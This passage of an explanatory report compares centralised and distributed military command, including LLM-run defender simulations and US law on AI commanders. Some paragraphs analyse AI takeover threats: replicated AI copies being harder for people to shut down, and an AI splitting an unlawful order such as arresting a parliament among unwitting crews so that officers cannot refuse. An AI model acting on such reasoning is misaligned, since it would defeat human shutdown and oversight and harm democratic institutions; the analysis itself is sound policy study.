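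When the Air Force completed SAGE in 1963, it had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three higher-level combat centres, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*. The narrator of an Air Force film, preserved by the Computer History Museum (2017), called it "a centralized defense system", though no single computer ran all of it. Each site had two computers so one could take over from the other. If an attack destroyed a whole direction centre, a surviving one was supposed to take over its communications links, according to an article republished by Pocket.

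A second computer in the same building protects against equipment failure but not against an attack on the building. Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by 1963 the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles, which made SAGE's value questionable. SAGE couldn't intercept missiles, and they could have destroyed its direction centres before any bomber arrived. SAGE proved that a central computer could direct weapons. Some sites stayed in service until 1982, but they never faced an attack, so nobody found out how well the system would have worked with half its centres destroyed.

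### Baran's grid of stations

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, studied how a military network could keep working after such an attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) started from two basic shapes, a star, in which every station connects only to a hub, and a grid, in which each station connects to several neighbours. Most real networks mixed the two, with small stars joined into a larger one. SAGE had roughly this shape, since its radars reported to direction centres, which reported to combat centres. Baran pointed out that destroying a few stations could cut communications in such a network.

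He then simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, 18 on each side. After each attack, he counted the stations in the largest group that was still connected, and treated smaller groups as useless. He also varied the number of links. The sparsest network that joins every station needs about one link per station, and he called this redundancy level one.

Level three was enough to withstand very heavy attacks. The network lost the stations that the weapons hit, but hardly any of the others lost contact. Adding more links helped little. As the attack grew heavier, the grid held together up to a breaking point and then deteriorated rapidly.

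Extra links helped only if messages could change route. Baran compared his grid with a network in which each pair of stations had three separate routes, fixed in advance. That network did much worse, because two stations lost contact once the enemy had broken all three of their routes, even if other routes between them remained. In Baran's design, each station used its own record of recent traffic to choose where to send a message next, so there was no central switchboard for the enemy to destroy.

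An enemy could still try to cut the grid in half, which in Baran's example meant breaking 32 links. If each weapon had a 50 per cent chance of breaking a link, the enemy would need 288 weapons, or nine per link, for a more than 90 per cent chance of breaking all 32. Even then, nearly half of the stations would remain in contact with each other.

If the only AI commander runs at one of the 324 stations in Baran's grid, losing that station ends central command even though the other 323 can still communicate. Baran's measure suits a central AI better than it suits autonomous weapons, which may be able to keep fighting outside the largest connected group.

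### How many units a network can lose

In a star network, removing the hub cuts off every other unit, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand.

A random network, in which units are linked at random, breaks up more gradually. If each unit has four links on average, and an attack removes a share f of the units at random, each survivor has on average 4 × (1 − f) surviving neighbours. A message can keep spreading as long as each unit that receives it can pass it to more than one new unit on average. So 4 × (1 − f) has to be more than 1, which means that f has to stay below 75 per cent.

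The largest connected group shrinks well before that point. It contains about 80 per cent of the survivors after a random loss of half the units, but only about 31 per cent of them, or 9 per cent of the original force, after a loss of 70 per cent. Saying that the network "survives" 70 per cent losses might therefore lead a commander to overestimate how many units remain connected.

Real forces also lack the random network's long-distance links. A radio reaches nearby units that are not behind a hill, so a ground force's network is more like a grid. In a large square grid, where each unit has links to its four nearest neighbours, random losses break up the network when about 41 per cent of units are gone, compared with 75 per cent in a random network with the same number of links. A ridge or a river can weaken the network further by leaving two halves of a force joined by only a handful of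 relays.

An enemy also chooses its targets. Imagine 1,000 drones divided equally among 20 relay vehicles, with every vehicle linked to the other 19. The average unit has about 2.3 links, and a random network with that average would hold together until it had lost about 57 per cent of its units at random. But the enemy can isolate all the drones by destroying the 20 vehicles, which make up 2 per cent of the force. Relays transmit constantly, so they are also among the easiest units to find.

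A government could run copies of its AI at several sites. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each site, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five copies survives is about 97 per cent. But if the attack also splits the network, two surviving copies may each take command of part of the force and send conflicting orders.

Engineers usually prevent this by letting a copy act only while it can reach a majority of the original copies, so three of the five must survive. If each site has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, a majority also survives 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than relying on a single site. In a lighter attack that leaves each site with an 80 per cent chance, a majority survives 94 per cent of the time.

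A single hub, which a government would regard as a weakness, makes it easier to stop an AI that has taken control without authority, because people can switch the AI off or cut its cables in one place. If copies at five sites can take over from each other, people have to find and stop enough of the copies to end the AI's control. A government that builds its AI commander to survive an enemy's attack therefore also makes it harder for its own people to shut down.

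### Matching weapons to targets

Once a force can communicate, someone or something has to decide which weapon attacks which target. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In the usual version each target has a value, each weapon has some chance of destroying each target, and the planner tries to leave as little enemy value standing as possible. A target's expected surviving value is its value multiplied by the chance that every weapon sent against it fails:

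expected surviving value of target j = wⱼ × (1 − p₁ⱼ) × (1 − p₂ⱼ) × …

Here wⱼ is the target's value, and p₁ⱼ, p₂ⱼ and so on are each assigned weapon's chance of destroying it. The planner adds this up over all the targets.

Three drones and three targets make a small invented example. The table gives each drone's chance of destroying each target.

| | Radar (value 10) | Rocket launcher (value 6) | Fuel lorry (value 4) |
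|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Drone B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Drone C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each drone makes the best choice for itself, all three attack the radar. They almost certainly destroy it, but the expected value destroyed is only 9.76 out of 20, because no drone attacks anything else.

A central computer that has the whole table can try all 27 allocations. The best sends A to the launcher, B to the radar and C to the lorry, and destroys 13.2 on average (4.2 + 7 + 2). It works because A is much better than the other drones against the launcher, while B is nearly as good as A against the radar. This allocation is easy to miss because A is also the best drone against the radar.

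Checking every possible allocation of weapons to targets soon becomes impossible as their numbers grow. Twenty weapons and twenty targets have about 10²⁶ possible allocations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than three billion years. Better exact methods skip most of the possibilities, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large case quickly. In a large battle a central computer would therefore use a fast approximation, which isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

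An auction lets the drones divide the targets among themselves without a central controller. Each drone bids the value it expects to destroy and keeps a list of the highest bid it has received for each target. A drone that has been outbid on one target bids for another. Suppose A and C are too far apart to communicate directly, but both can reach B. In the first round, A bids 8 for the radar, B bids 7 and C bids 6. B receives A's bid and drops the radar, and C does the same when it receives B's. In the next round, B bids 2 for the lorry and C bids 3 for the launcher. Neither is outbid, and after another exchange or two all three drones have the same list.

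This allocation destroys 13.0 on average, slightly less than the best one. The auction gave the radar to the highest bidder regardless of how badly the launcher needed A.

If C loses contact, the central computer can direct only A and B, C does nothing, and the expected result falls to 11.2. In the auction, C no longer receives any bids, so both A and C attack the radar, and the expected result is also 11.2. The central plan has the advantage that C remains available for later use. But if the central computer fails before it has sent any orders, no drone under its control attacks anything, while the auction still works because it doesn't use that computer.

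*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) tested a more flexible auction that can send several weapons against one target. Each unit bases its bid on how much a weapon would improve the current plan, and all the units then accept the best bids that don't affect each other. In 100 small random problems, with up to five targets and nine weapons, the median result almost matched the optimum after one or two rounds of messages. In the example above, this method would also stop at 13.0, because moving any single drone makes the result worse and reaching 13.2 requires all three to change targets.

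The method has no central controller, but it still depends on the network because, in each round, every unit waits until it has received bids from all the others, directly or through relays. A single jammed or destroyed unit could hold up all the others unless engineers added a time limit. The published tests did not include lost messages. Australia's defence research agency supported the work, and two of the paper's four authors work there.

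Local decisions can also be good for one unit and bad for the force. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) describe how a traffic junction that clears its own queue quickly may send too many cars to the next one. Similarly, an air defence battery that fires at every target in range could run out of missiles and leave its neighbours to face the next wave without its support. Ding and Pournaras still favour distributed control for power grids and roads because it can keep working when parts fail.

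### A simulated contest between a commander and an auction

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) directly compares central and distributed control. In the simulation, four defenders protect a small region against two or four intruders for 40 seconds. A defender destroys an intruder by getting very close to it, which also puts the defender out of action. The researchers count a breach if any intruder enters the region. A language model makes the decisions for each side once a second, and simpler software steers every agent ten times a second.

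The experiment compared three kinds of defending team. In the commander team, one defender's model assigned tasks to all four defenders. In the consensus team, each defender bid for tasks and an auction settled conflicts. The independent team used the same bids without the auction, so each defender took the task it rated highest. All three teams used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model.

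Each team played from 30 starting positions, with both numbers of intruders, under five network conditions, for a total of 900 games. The conditions were a perfect network, scattered message loss, the same average loss arriving in bursts, false reports from one defender, and a short radio range that forced defenders to relay messages.

In the games without false reports, intruders got through 15 per cent of the time against the consensus team, 32 per cent against the commander and 29 per cent against the independent team. The commander's rate was 17 percentage points higher than the consensus team's (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 24), and the independent team's was 14 points higher (interval 6 to 22). The 3-point gap between the commander and the independent team could easily be due to chance (interval −5 to +11).

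Most of the difference came from games with four intruders, where the commander's rate was 30 points above the consensus team's (18 to 42). With two intruders, breaches were rare for everyone.

Scattered message loss changed no team's breach rate by more than 2 percentage points. The other three faults raised the commander's breach rate more than the other teams'. The table shows how much each team's breach rate differed from its rate on the perfect network, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

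| Fault | Commander | Consensus team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst loss | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| False reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Short radio range | +18 (+1 to +36) | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

The interval for the commander's rise under short radio range barely excludes zero. The intervals for the other two rises include zero, and 30 starting positions are too few to rule out chance.

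The result for short radio range has a plausible explanation. Only 61 per cent of the commander's orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The consensus team's network connected all its members in only 14 per cent of communication rounds, against 61 per cent for the commander's network, but a defender that lost contact could still act on its own bids. Some work was duplicated as a result, with two or more defenders having the same task in 27 per cent of checks, compared with none on the perfect network.

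A bad network explains only part of the commander's poor record. Even on the perfect network, intruders got through in 15 of its 60 games (25 per cent). The commander chose scouting for intruders in only 16 of 39,077 assignments, so intruders went unseen for 59 per cent of their time, against 41 per cent with the consensus team. This neglect of scouting is not inherent in central command.

The central commander did much better with a stronger model. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in charge, intruders got through in 8 of 60 games on the perfect network and 4 of 60 with false reports, compared with 15 and 22 under the cheaper model. The improvement with false reports was 30 percentage points (18 to 42). The stronger commander's 13 per cent on the perfect network was about as good as the consensus team's average. Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger commander with burst loss or short radio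 range, so the simulation doesn't show whether a capable central commander would also suffer most from a failing network.

Much of the consensus team's success also came from rules the researchers wrote. A fixed formula calculated the bids, and the model could adjust them only by choosing among prepared options. When the same cheap model could set the formula's weights itself, the consensus team's breach rate rose from 15 to 53 per cent, far above the commander's 32. Distributing the decisions did not help when the model had more freedom than it could use well.

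The test was deliberately simple. The agents moved as points on a flat surface, with no wind, and saw everything within their field of view perfectly. Each defender had the exact positions of its teammates even when it had lost contact with them. The simulation paused while the models answered, which took a median of 2 seconds for the cheaper model and 5.7 for the better one. Those delays would be long in a real fight, where the enemy keeps moving. If the commander was put out of action, another defender took over at once. The enemy therefore could not leave the team without a commander, which is what a real enemy would try first.

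Other studies have found central planning better than some forms of distributed planning. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2023), by Chen and colleagues, compared four designs for robots working together on tasks like those in a warehouse. The design in which robots settled everything by discussion had the lowest success rate. *COHERENT* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues' central planner also used fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes.

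*Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) reports that hybrids of central and local planning did best. On one task, a hybrid succeeded in 82.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 25 per cent for robots that discussed the task among themselves. The central planner scaled worst with the number of robots. None of the robots faced an opponent, and each model was assumed to have full information about its surroundings, an assumption that favours a central planner.

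Ullah and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who evaluated 260 combinations of AI agents and tasks and found that agents amplified errors more when they didn't communicate than when they were centrally coordinated. The simulation's independent team also did badly, so these findings fit it better than they first appear to. Its consensus team did well because it settled conflicts by auction, a procedure that language models lack when they only talk to each other.

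### Central and dispersed forces in war

Iraq's centralised air defence system lost its control centres in the 1991 Gulf War. Its French-built network, Kari, connected radars, missiles and fighters through sector centres to a headquarters in Baghdad. American and allied aircraft attacked these centres from the first night. Many missile batteries survived, but they lost the shared warning of when and where to look. A crew that searched with its own radar risked attracting a missile. The batteries had no other way to coordinate, so they were worse off than a force that had planned to fight without a centre.

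Ukraine's drone crews are much more dispersed. Small teams control their own drones, so a strike on one team leaves the others flying. Ullah and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal article of September 2025 in which small groups of Ukrainian drones reportedly decide among themselves which one strikes and when. This method is close to the auction, but a brief report of its use doesn't show that it works better than having a human pilot choose.

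Dispersal has drawbacks for Ukraine too. A central authority could reduce the queues for radio frequencies and the losses to friendly jamming. Dispersal also did not protect the crews from the Starlink failure of July 2025, because they all relied on one company's network.

From 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards reorganised around provincial commands that were meant to keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. On 13 June 2025 Israel killed the Guards' commander, the head of their missile force and the chief of Iran's general staff. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel that evening.

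This is evidence that killing a few leaders does not stop a force, but it is weaker evidence for local control, because Iran's supreme leader began naming successors the same day. The 2026 strikes on Iran's leadership raise the same difficulty. Missiles launched after a commander's death look the same from outside whether they follow his earlier orders, his successor's orders or a local officer's decision.

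### Scattered drones under one instruction

Dispersed equipment can still be under central control, which is easy to overlook. A thousand drones hidden in separate barns have no hub for an enemy to bomb, but if they all run the same software, a single instruction may still control them all.

Baran (1962), in *On Distributed Communications Networks*, stated that reliability can improve exponentially as a planner adds spare parts, if whatever disrupts one part is roughly independent of what disrupts the others. If three relays each fail independently 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together on 0.1 per cent of occasions. If they also share software that crashes 2 per cent of the time, all three fail on about 2.1 per cent of occasions. Adding more relays with the same software would not bring this below 2 per cent.

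In a smaller set of games in their simulation, Ullah and colleagues gave the defenders' models a picture of each object in the sky. When the pictures showed attack drones, a consensus team running GPT-6.1 Sol destroyed all 20 intruders over five games. When the pictures showed drones built from stuffed birds instead, the team destroyed only 4 of 20. A commander using the same model destroyed 14 with the first pictures and 2 with the second. Although the consensus team had no central commander to deceive, its defenders' models all made much the same mistake.

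The researchers then added one sentence to every defender's instructions, warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. Each team destroyed 14 of 20 intruders. Five games are too few for precise estimates, but the warning changed the behaviour of a team that had no central commander.

In the same way, a central AI could command drones that divide targets by auction. It would do this by loading the target values before take-off. In the example with three drones, if the AI sets the radar's value to zero instead of 10, none of them will bid for the radar, and they will divide the other targets without any further message from the AI. If the enemy then destroys the AI's data centre, the drones will still leave the radar alone.

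## Who has authority to give the orders

A drone carries out any instruction that arrives in the correct format with the correct codes, even a target list with an instruction to ignore an enemy radar. Officers and soldiers also need to know whether the sender had the authority to give the order. In the United States, that authority starts with the president and passes down through people who hold particular posts, and no law gives any of it to a machine.

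### From the president to the unit

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, orders for operations normally go from the president to the defence secretary, then to the head of a combatant command. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* describes these commands as the top-level organisations that plan and run operations for a region or for one function across the whole force. Their commanders direct lower headquarters, which direct the units. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer, advises the president and may relay orders, but commands no combat forces.

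The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services recruit, train and equip forces, then hand them to the combatant commands. An American tank crew in Poland may therefore get its orders through US European Command, while the Army decides what software the tank runs. An AI directing operations for European Command would have no authority to change that software. Most National Guard units answer to their state governors until the president calls them into federal service.

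An AI could enter the chain of command without any change in the law if a person issued its orders as their own. A general could approve each order, or tell units to carry out whatever the system sends them in a given area for the next six hours. Either way, the orders would legally be the general's. The second arrangement would be close to AI command in practice. Nobody has tested in court how far such a delegation can go.

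An AI that held authority in its own right would need more changes.

| Decision | Who makes it now | What would have to change for an AI to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a campaign | The president | The Constitution |
| Running operations in a region | A combatant commander, who must be an officer | An act of Congress |
| Giving an order that it is a crime to disobey | A member of the armed forces | An act of Congress |
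| Approving a target | A commander, or someone acting for the commander | Pentagon doctrine and the commander's own rules |
| Fielding a weapon that selects its own targets | Senior Pentagon officials, in most cases after a review | A Pentagon directive |

The rules that govern weapons most directly are the easiest to change, because the Pentagon wrote them and can rewrite them. A US administration that wanted an AI to run much of the military might not need a vote in Congress, as long as the orders were still issued in a person's name.

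### What the rules require of human judgement

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that the quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, similarly complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

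The directive also applies only to weapons, so it does not cover the headquarters that command them. If an AI picks a target and a tank crew fires at it, the tank is not an autonomous weapon, even if the crew never question the choice. An AI commander could probably direct a good deal of fighting through weapons that the directive does not treat as autonomous.

The directive may already be out of date. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president was directing the military to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum from early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished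 the revision.

The Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. The chapter says the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

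A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical. The official also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements are compatible with the doctrine because they describe current practice, not the future covered in the new chapter.

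In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would also have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking the weapons, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

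### Nuclear weapons

The president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons and needs nobody's consent. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to that decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment binds a later president. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit by law using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that.

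A president could keep the final decision and still depend heavily on AI. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, expected machines to do most of the work of assessing an enemy's actions and narrowing the possible responses. General John Hyten, then the second most senior US officer, had said that the nuclear command system was "intertwined" with JADC2, the network for conventional forces. A mistaken report about a conventional battle could therefore affect a nuclear warning.

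Some analysts want to automate the decision itself. In a commentary cited by Klare, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new missiles may leave leaders too little time to respond. The existing system could give them up to 30 minutes after an intercontinental missile launch, but some newer weapons may arrive in five. Lowther and McGiffin suggested an AI that detects an attack, then decides and directs the response according to choices made in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI in general, said the country did not need such a system.

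Shanahan has the stronger argument. American missile submarines at sea would probably survive a surprise attack, so a president doesn't have to retaliate within five minutes. The harder problem is that an attack might kill the president or destroy the links to the submarines. But a government can prepare for that with designated successors and backup transmitters, without the risk that a machine starts a nuclear war on a false alarm.

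### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The military has 11 combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The change would centralise an organisation, but nothing in the published plans would put an AI in command.

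Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". The Vanguard USA explains that these would give it control over people, money and procurement, as well as over forces in operations. The nearest precedent is US Special Operations Command. It buys its own specialised equipment, but its troops usually fight under a regional commander.

A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, gives the planners only until the end of December to consult Congress about the new powers and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. The command's initial capability is due less than nine months later, on 1 October. Vincent reports that a new unified command needs legislation. This is clearest for the service-like powers, because an existing law already lets the president establish combatant commands. The memo adds that without new legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities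 as necessary". Hegseth could therefore do some of this without Congress, but he can't delegate powers he doesn't have or spend money that Congress hasn't approved.

Congress may give the command neither the powers nor the money it needs. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has cast doubt on the command, although the Senate committee's draft bill proposes something similar. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the start-up money was to come from a separate spending bill that might not pass. Rogers has since said that this $350 billion bill "is not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He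 thought a version with around $100 billion for defence had better prospects. The Pentagon had asked for $54 billion for the drone group that is supposed to help launch the command.

Critics also object to the command's design. Mark Cancian, an analyst quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, said that combatant commands normally operate forces, so one that mainly buys equipment would need many new powers. He preferred the model of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. He thought it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to take over drone operations, because drone crews have to work closely with the troops around them, not for someone far away. John Ferrari, a retired general, said that none of the officials presenting the plan knew how to build such a command, but he didn't think they should be expected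 to, since they would set the direction and a commander would build it.

The Senate's version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, has drawn other objections. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities says it would duplicate work done elsewhere. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, expects it to seek a larger mission, as other commands have. The Pentagon had considered cutting the number of combatant commands from 11 to eight. Supporters reply that scattered programmes have been too slow. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee, wants the command to standardise how all the services use uncrewed systems.

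Cancian's objection matters most for AI command. A purchasing headquarters can give thousands of drones the same software without deciding where any of them fly. The Senate version would use its forces through other commands, which partly answers Cancian's concern. Hegseth has also promised to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. But his new command's responsibilities would include command and control systems, so it could choose the software through which drones receive orders. A common system would save much of the work for a later government that wanted to put an AI in charge.

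### What mission command asks of a machine

Cancian's preference for local control fits mission command, which most Western armed forces say they practise. Commanders give subordinates the aim and the limits and let them choose the method. The practice goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. Forces differ in how far they follow it, and the US habit of approving individual targets from far away shows how easily senior commanders abandon it.

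Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to keep the enemy from crossing a bridge before midnight, but finds refugees on it. Because she understands that the aim is delay, she blocks the road on the enemy's side instead of blowing up the bridge. A machine given the same order would need to reach the same conclusion without further instructions.

Hepworth and colleagues examine which principles of mission command a machine could meet, using ratings from a 2020 study by Bunker.

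| Principle | Could a machine meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't return it |
| Shared understanding | Partly | It can share a technical picture, but perhaps not an ethical one |
| Commander's intent | Partly | An aim can limit what it does, but battlefield confusion may obscure the aim |
| Mission orders | Partly | Simple tasks are clear, but broad ones include unstated actions |
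| Disciplined initiative | Partly | The more complex the situation, the greater the risk that it exceeds its limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | It can calculate a risk and choose an action |

Machines also get a yes for competence in the ratings, which predate current language models. These models are much better at working out what an ordinary sentence implies, and one might well infer that refugees change what the order about the bridge requires. The rating for risk acceptance seems too generous. A machine can calculate that an attack has a 20 per cent chance of killing civilians, but deciding whether the aim justifies that chance is a moral judgement, and the machine won't be held accountable for the result.

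Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts on its own within a human commander's intent. They think constant human control of each machine would lose the speed that makes autonomy useful, and would fail whenever the enemy broke the communications link. Devitt similarly proposes that a commander could write down in advance what a machine may do in various situations, as a patient can write medical instructions for a time when he can't speak. Instructions loaded into a drone before take-off already do this in a simple form.

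The proposal keeps a person in command. Under centralised AI command, the machine would instead set the aim and people would carry it out. Mutual trust would then be a more serious problem, because soldiers would have to risk their lives for a commander that faces no risk itself. Hepworth and colleagues argue that every use of an autonomous weapon can be traced back through a chain of responsible people. This is persuasive when an officer sends one drone into one area, but much less so when an AI has made thousands of decisions that the responsible general never saw.

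### Does war give an AI clear goals and good data?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Texas National Security Review, 2023) that AI succeeds in business because institutions create the right conditions for it. Companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems, and laws that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. War is rare, confusing and lawless by comparison, and the enemy tries to make it more so. An AI that works well in a warehouse may therefore fail in a battle.

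Lindsay cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence project of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. The programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because people fix it in the field, and Parnas pointed out that programmers had flown out to Navy ships to do this, but they would have no time to do it in a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

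According to Lindsay, automation also creates work for people. Cars replaced horses, but they needed roads, garages and petrol stations. An AI commander would similarly need people to maintain its data, settle disputes about its goals and fix its mistakes. He therefore expects armed forces to use AI mostly in orderly settings and to become more bureaucratic as they do, perhaps until nobody can manage the complexity.

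The war in Ukraine has weakened the part of this argument about data. Ukrainian drones film the fighting every day, and Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had gathered two million hours of footage. Engineers also fix drone software within weeks or days, so a long war gives them the time that Parnas thought they would lack. Missile defences have since shot down many real missiles, though in smaller attacks than the one he had in mind. Current AI models also learn from general text and can apply this knowledge to situations not found in any military data set.

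The argument about goals has held up better. A model can learn to recognise a tank from two million hours of video, but the footage doesn't show whether to commit the last reserves to holding a town. Generals and politicians disagree about such choices, and often keep the aim vague so that they can work together. An AI commander would need someone to decide, for example, how many soldiers the town is worth. Human commanders face the same vague aims, but they can ask what a minister really wants and share the blame if they guess wrong.

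### China and Russia

China and Russia have more centralised traditions, though these may not suit an AI commander. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A unit's commander shares authority with a political commissar, and party committees take the major decisions. Chinese military writers have long complained about commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions. AI that advises such commanders is therefore attractive, and Klare reports that China is investing in software to combine data and support decisions.

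Chinese specialists doubt that their forces are ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2017 and 2022. The writers worried about data quality, network security, sensor performance and the difficulty of testing AI. American forces face much the same obstacles, so centralised authority hasn't removed them, though some may have eased since the articles appeared. An AI that made real decisions would also take power from party committees. Specialists could criticise sensors more safely than party control, so the articles probably understate the political obstacles.

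Russia opened a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow in 2014, which collects information from many sources and guides senior officers on how to respond. It could be a natural place to install an AI, but a central headquarters did not prevent confusion in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russian generals repeatedly went to the front to get stalled units moving, and Ukraine killed several of them. Observers blamed poor communications and junior officers who were reluctant to act without orders. Poor communications would also hamper an AI in Moscow, and officers used to waiting for orders would be less able to manage when they lost contact with it.

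The Soviet Union came closest to automating the order to launch nuclear weapons. It built a system called Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could retaliate. If the system detected a nuclear explosion and received no signals from Moscow, it would inform launch officers, who then had authority to fire without further instructions. In Klare's account, people still had to carry out the launch. Russian media say that the system still exists and uses some form of AI.

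### When soldiers refuse

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and the law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. A soldier who refuses an order therefore risks punishment if a court later decides that it was lawful. Disobeying a member of the armed forces can be a crime, but an AI is not a member, so prosecutors would have to show that a person with authority had told the soldier to follow the AI's orders.

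A refusal delays action even when it is mistaken. If a crew waits ten minutes for an officer to confirm an AI's order, the enemy column may have crossed the river by then. A government that wanted fast AI command would therefore try to reduce such delays through training, penalties or uncrewed weapons.

The best-known case of a useful pause happened in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, wasn't sure the warning was genuine. He waited before reporting to his superiors, then told them he believed it was a computer error, which it was. Engineers can program a machine to report how uncertain its conclusions are, so Klare goes too far in arguing that machines are incapable of such doubts. But Petrov doubted the warning system itself, and an AI that relied on the same system might not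 have done so. If the attack had been real, his hesitation would have used up several of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond.

Refusal has also stopped an attempt to seize power. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But one refusal may not be enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed him from command and later imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

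The position of the people who might refuse therefore matters as much as their number. If an unlawful order has to pass through three officers, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, it gets through one time in eight. If an AI instead sends the order straight to ten tank crews, each with the same independent chance of refusing, five tanks will move on average, and the chance that none moves is about one in 1,000. An AI that bypasses the officers removes most of the protection that refusals provide, even if every tank still has a crew.

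Soldiers also have to recognise that an order is wrong. An AI could tell one crew to block a road, another to jam radios and a third to guard a building, perhaps without any of them realising that they were helping to arrest a parliament. A human plotter could split the tasks the same way, but would usually need a staff to work out the details, and any member of that staff might refuse or warn others.

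When weapons have no crew, the people who can still refuse an order are mainly the ground crews, and their refusal comes too late to stop drones that are already armed and charged.

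## Buying and connecting the systems

An AI with lawful authority over all of a country's armed forces could still be unable to get many of its orders to the weapons. Different services bought those weapons decades apart, and much of the equipment can't exchange data. The United States has been trying to fix this for more than twenty years.

### Why two weapons can't exchange data

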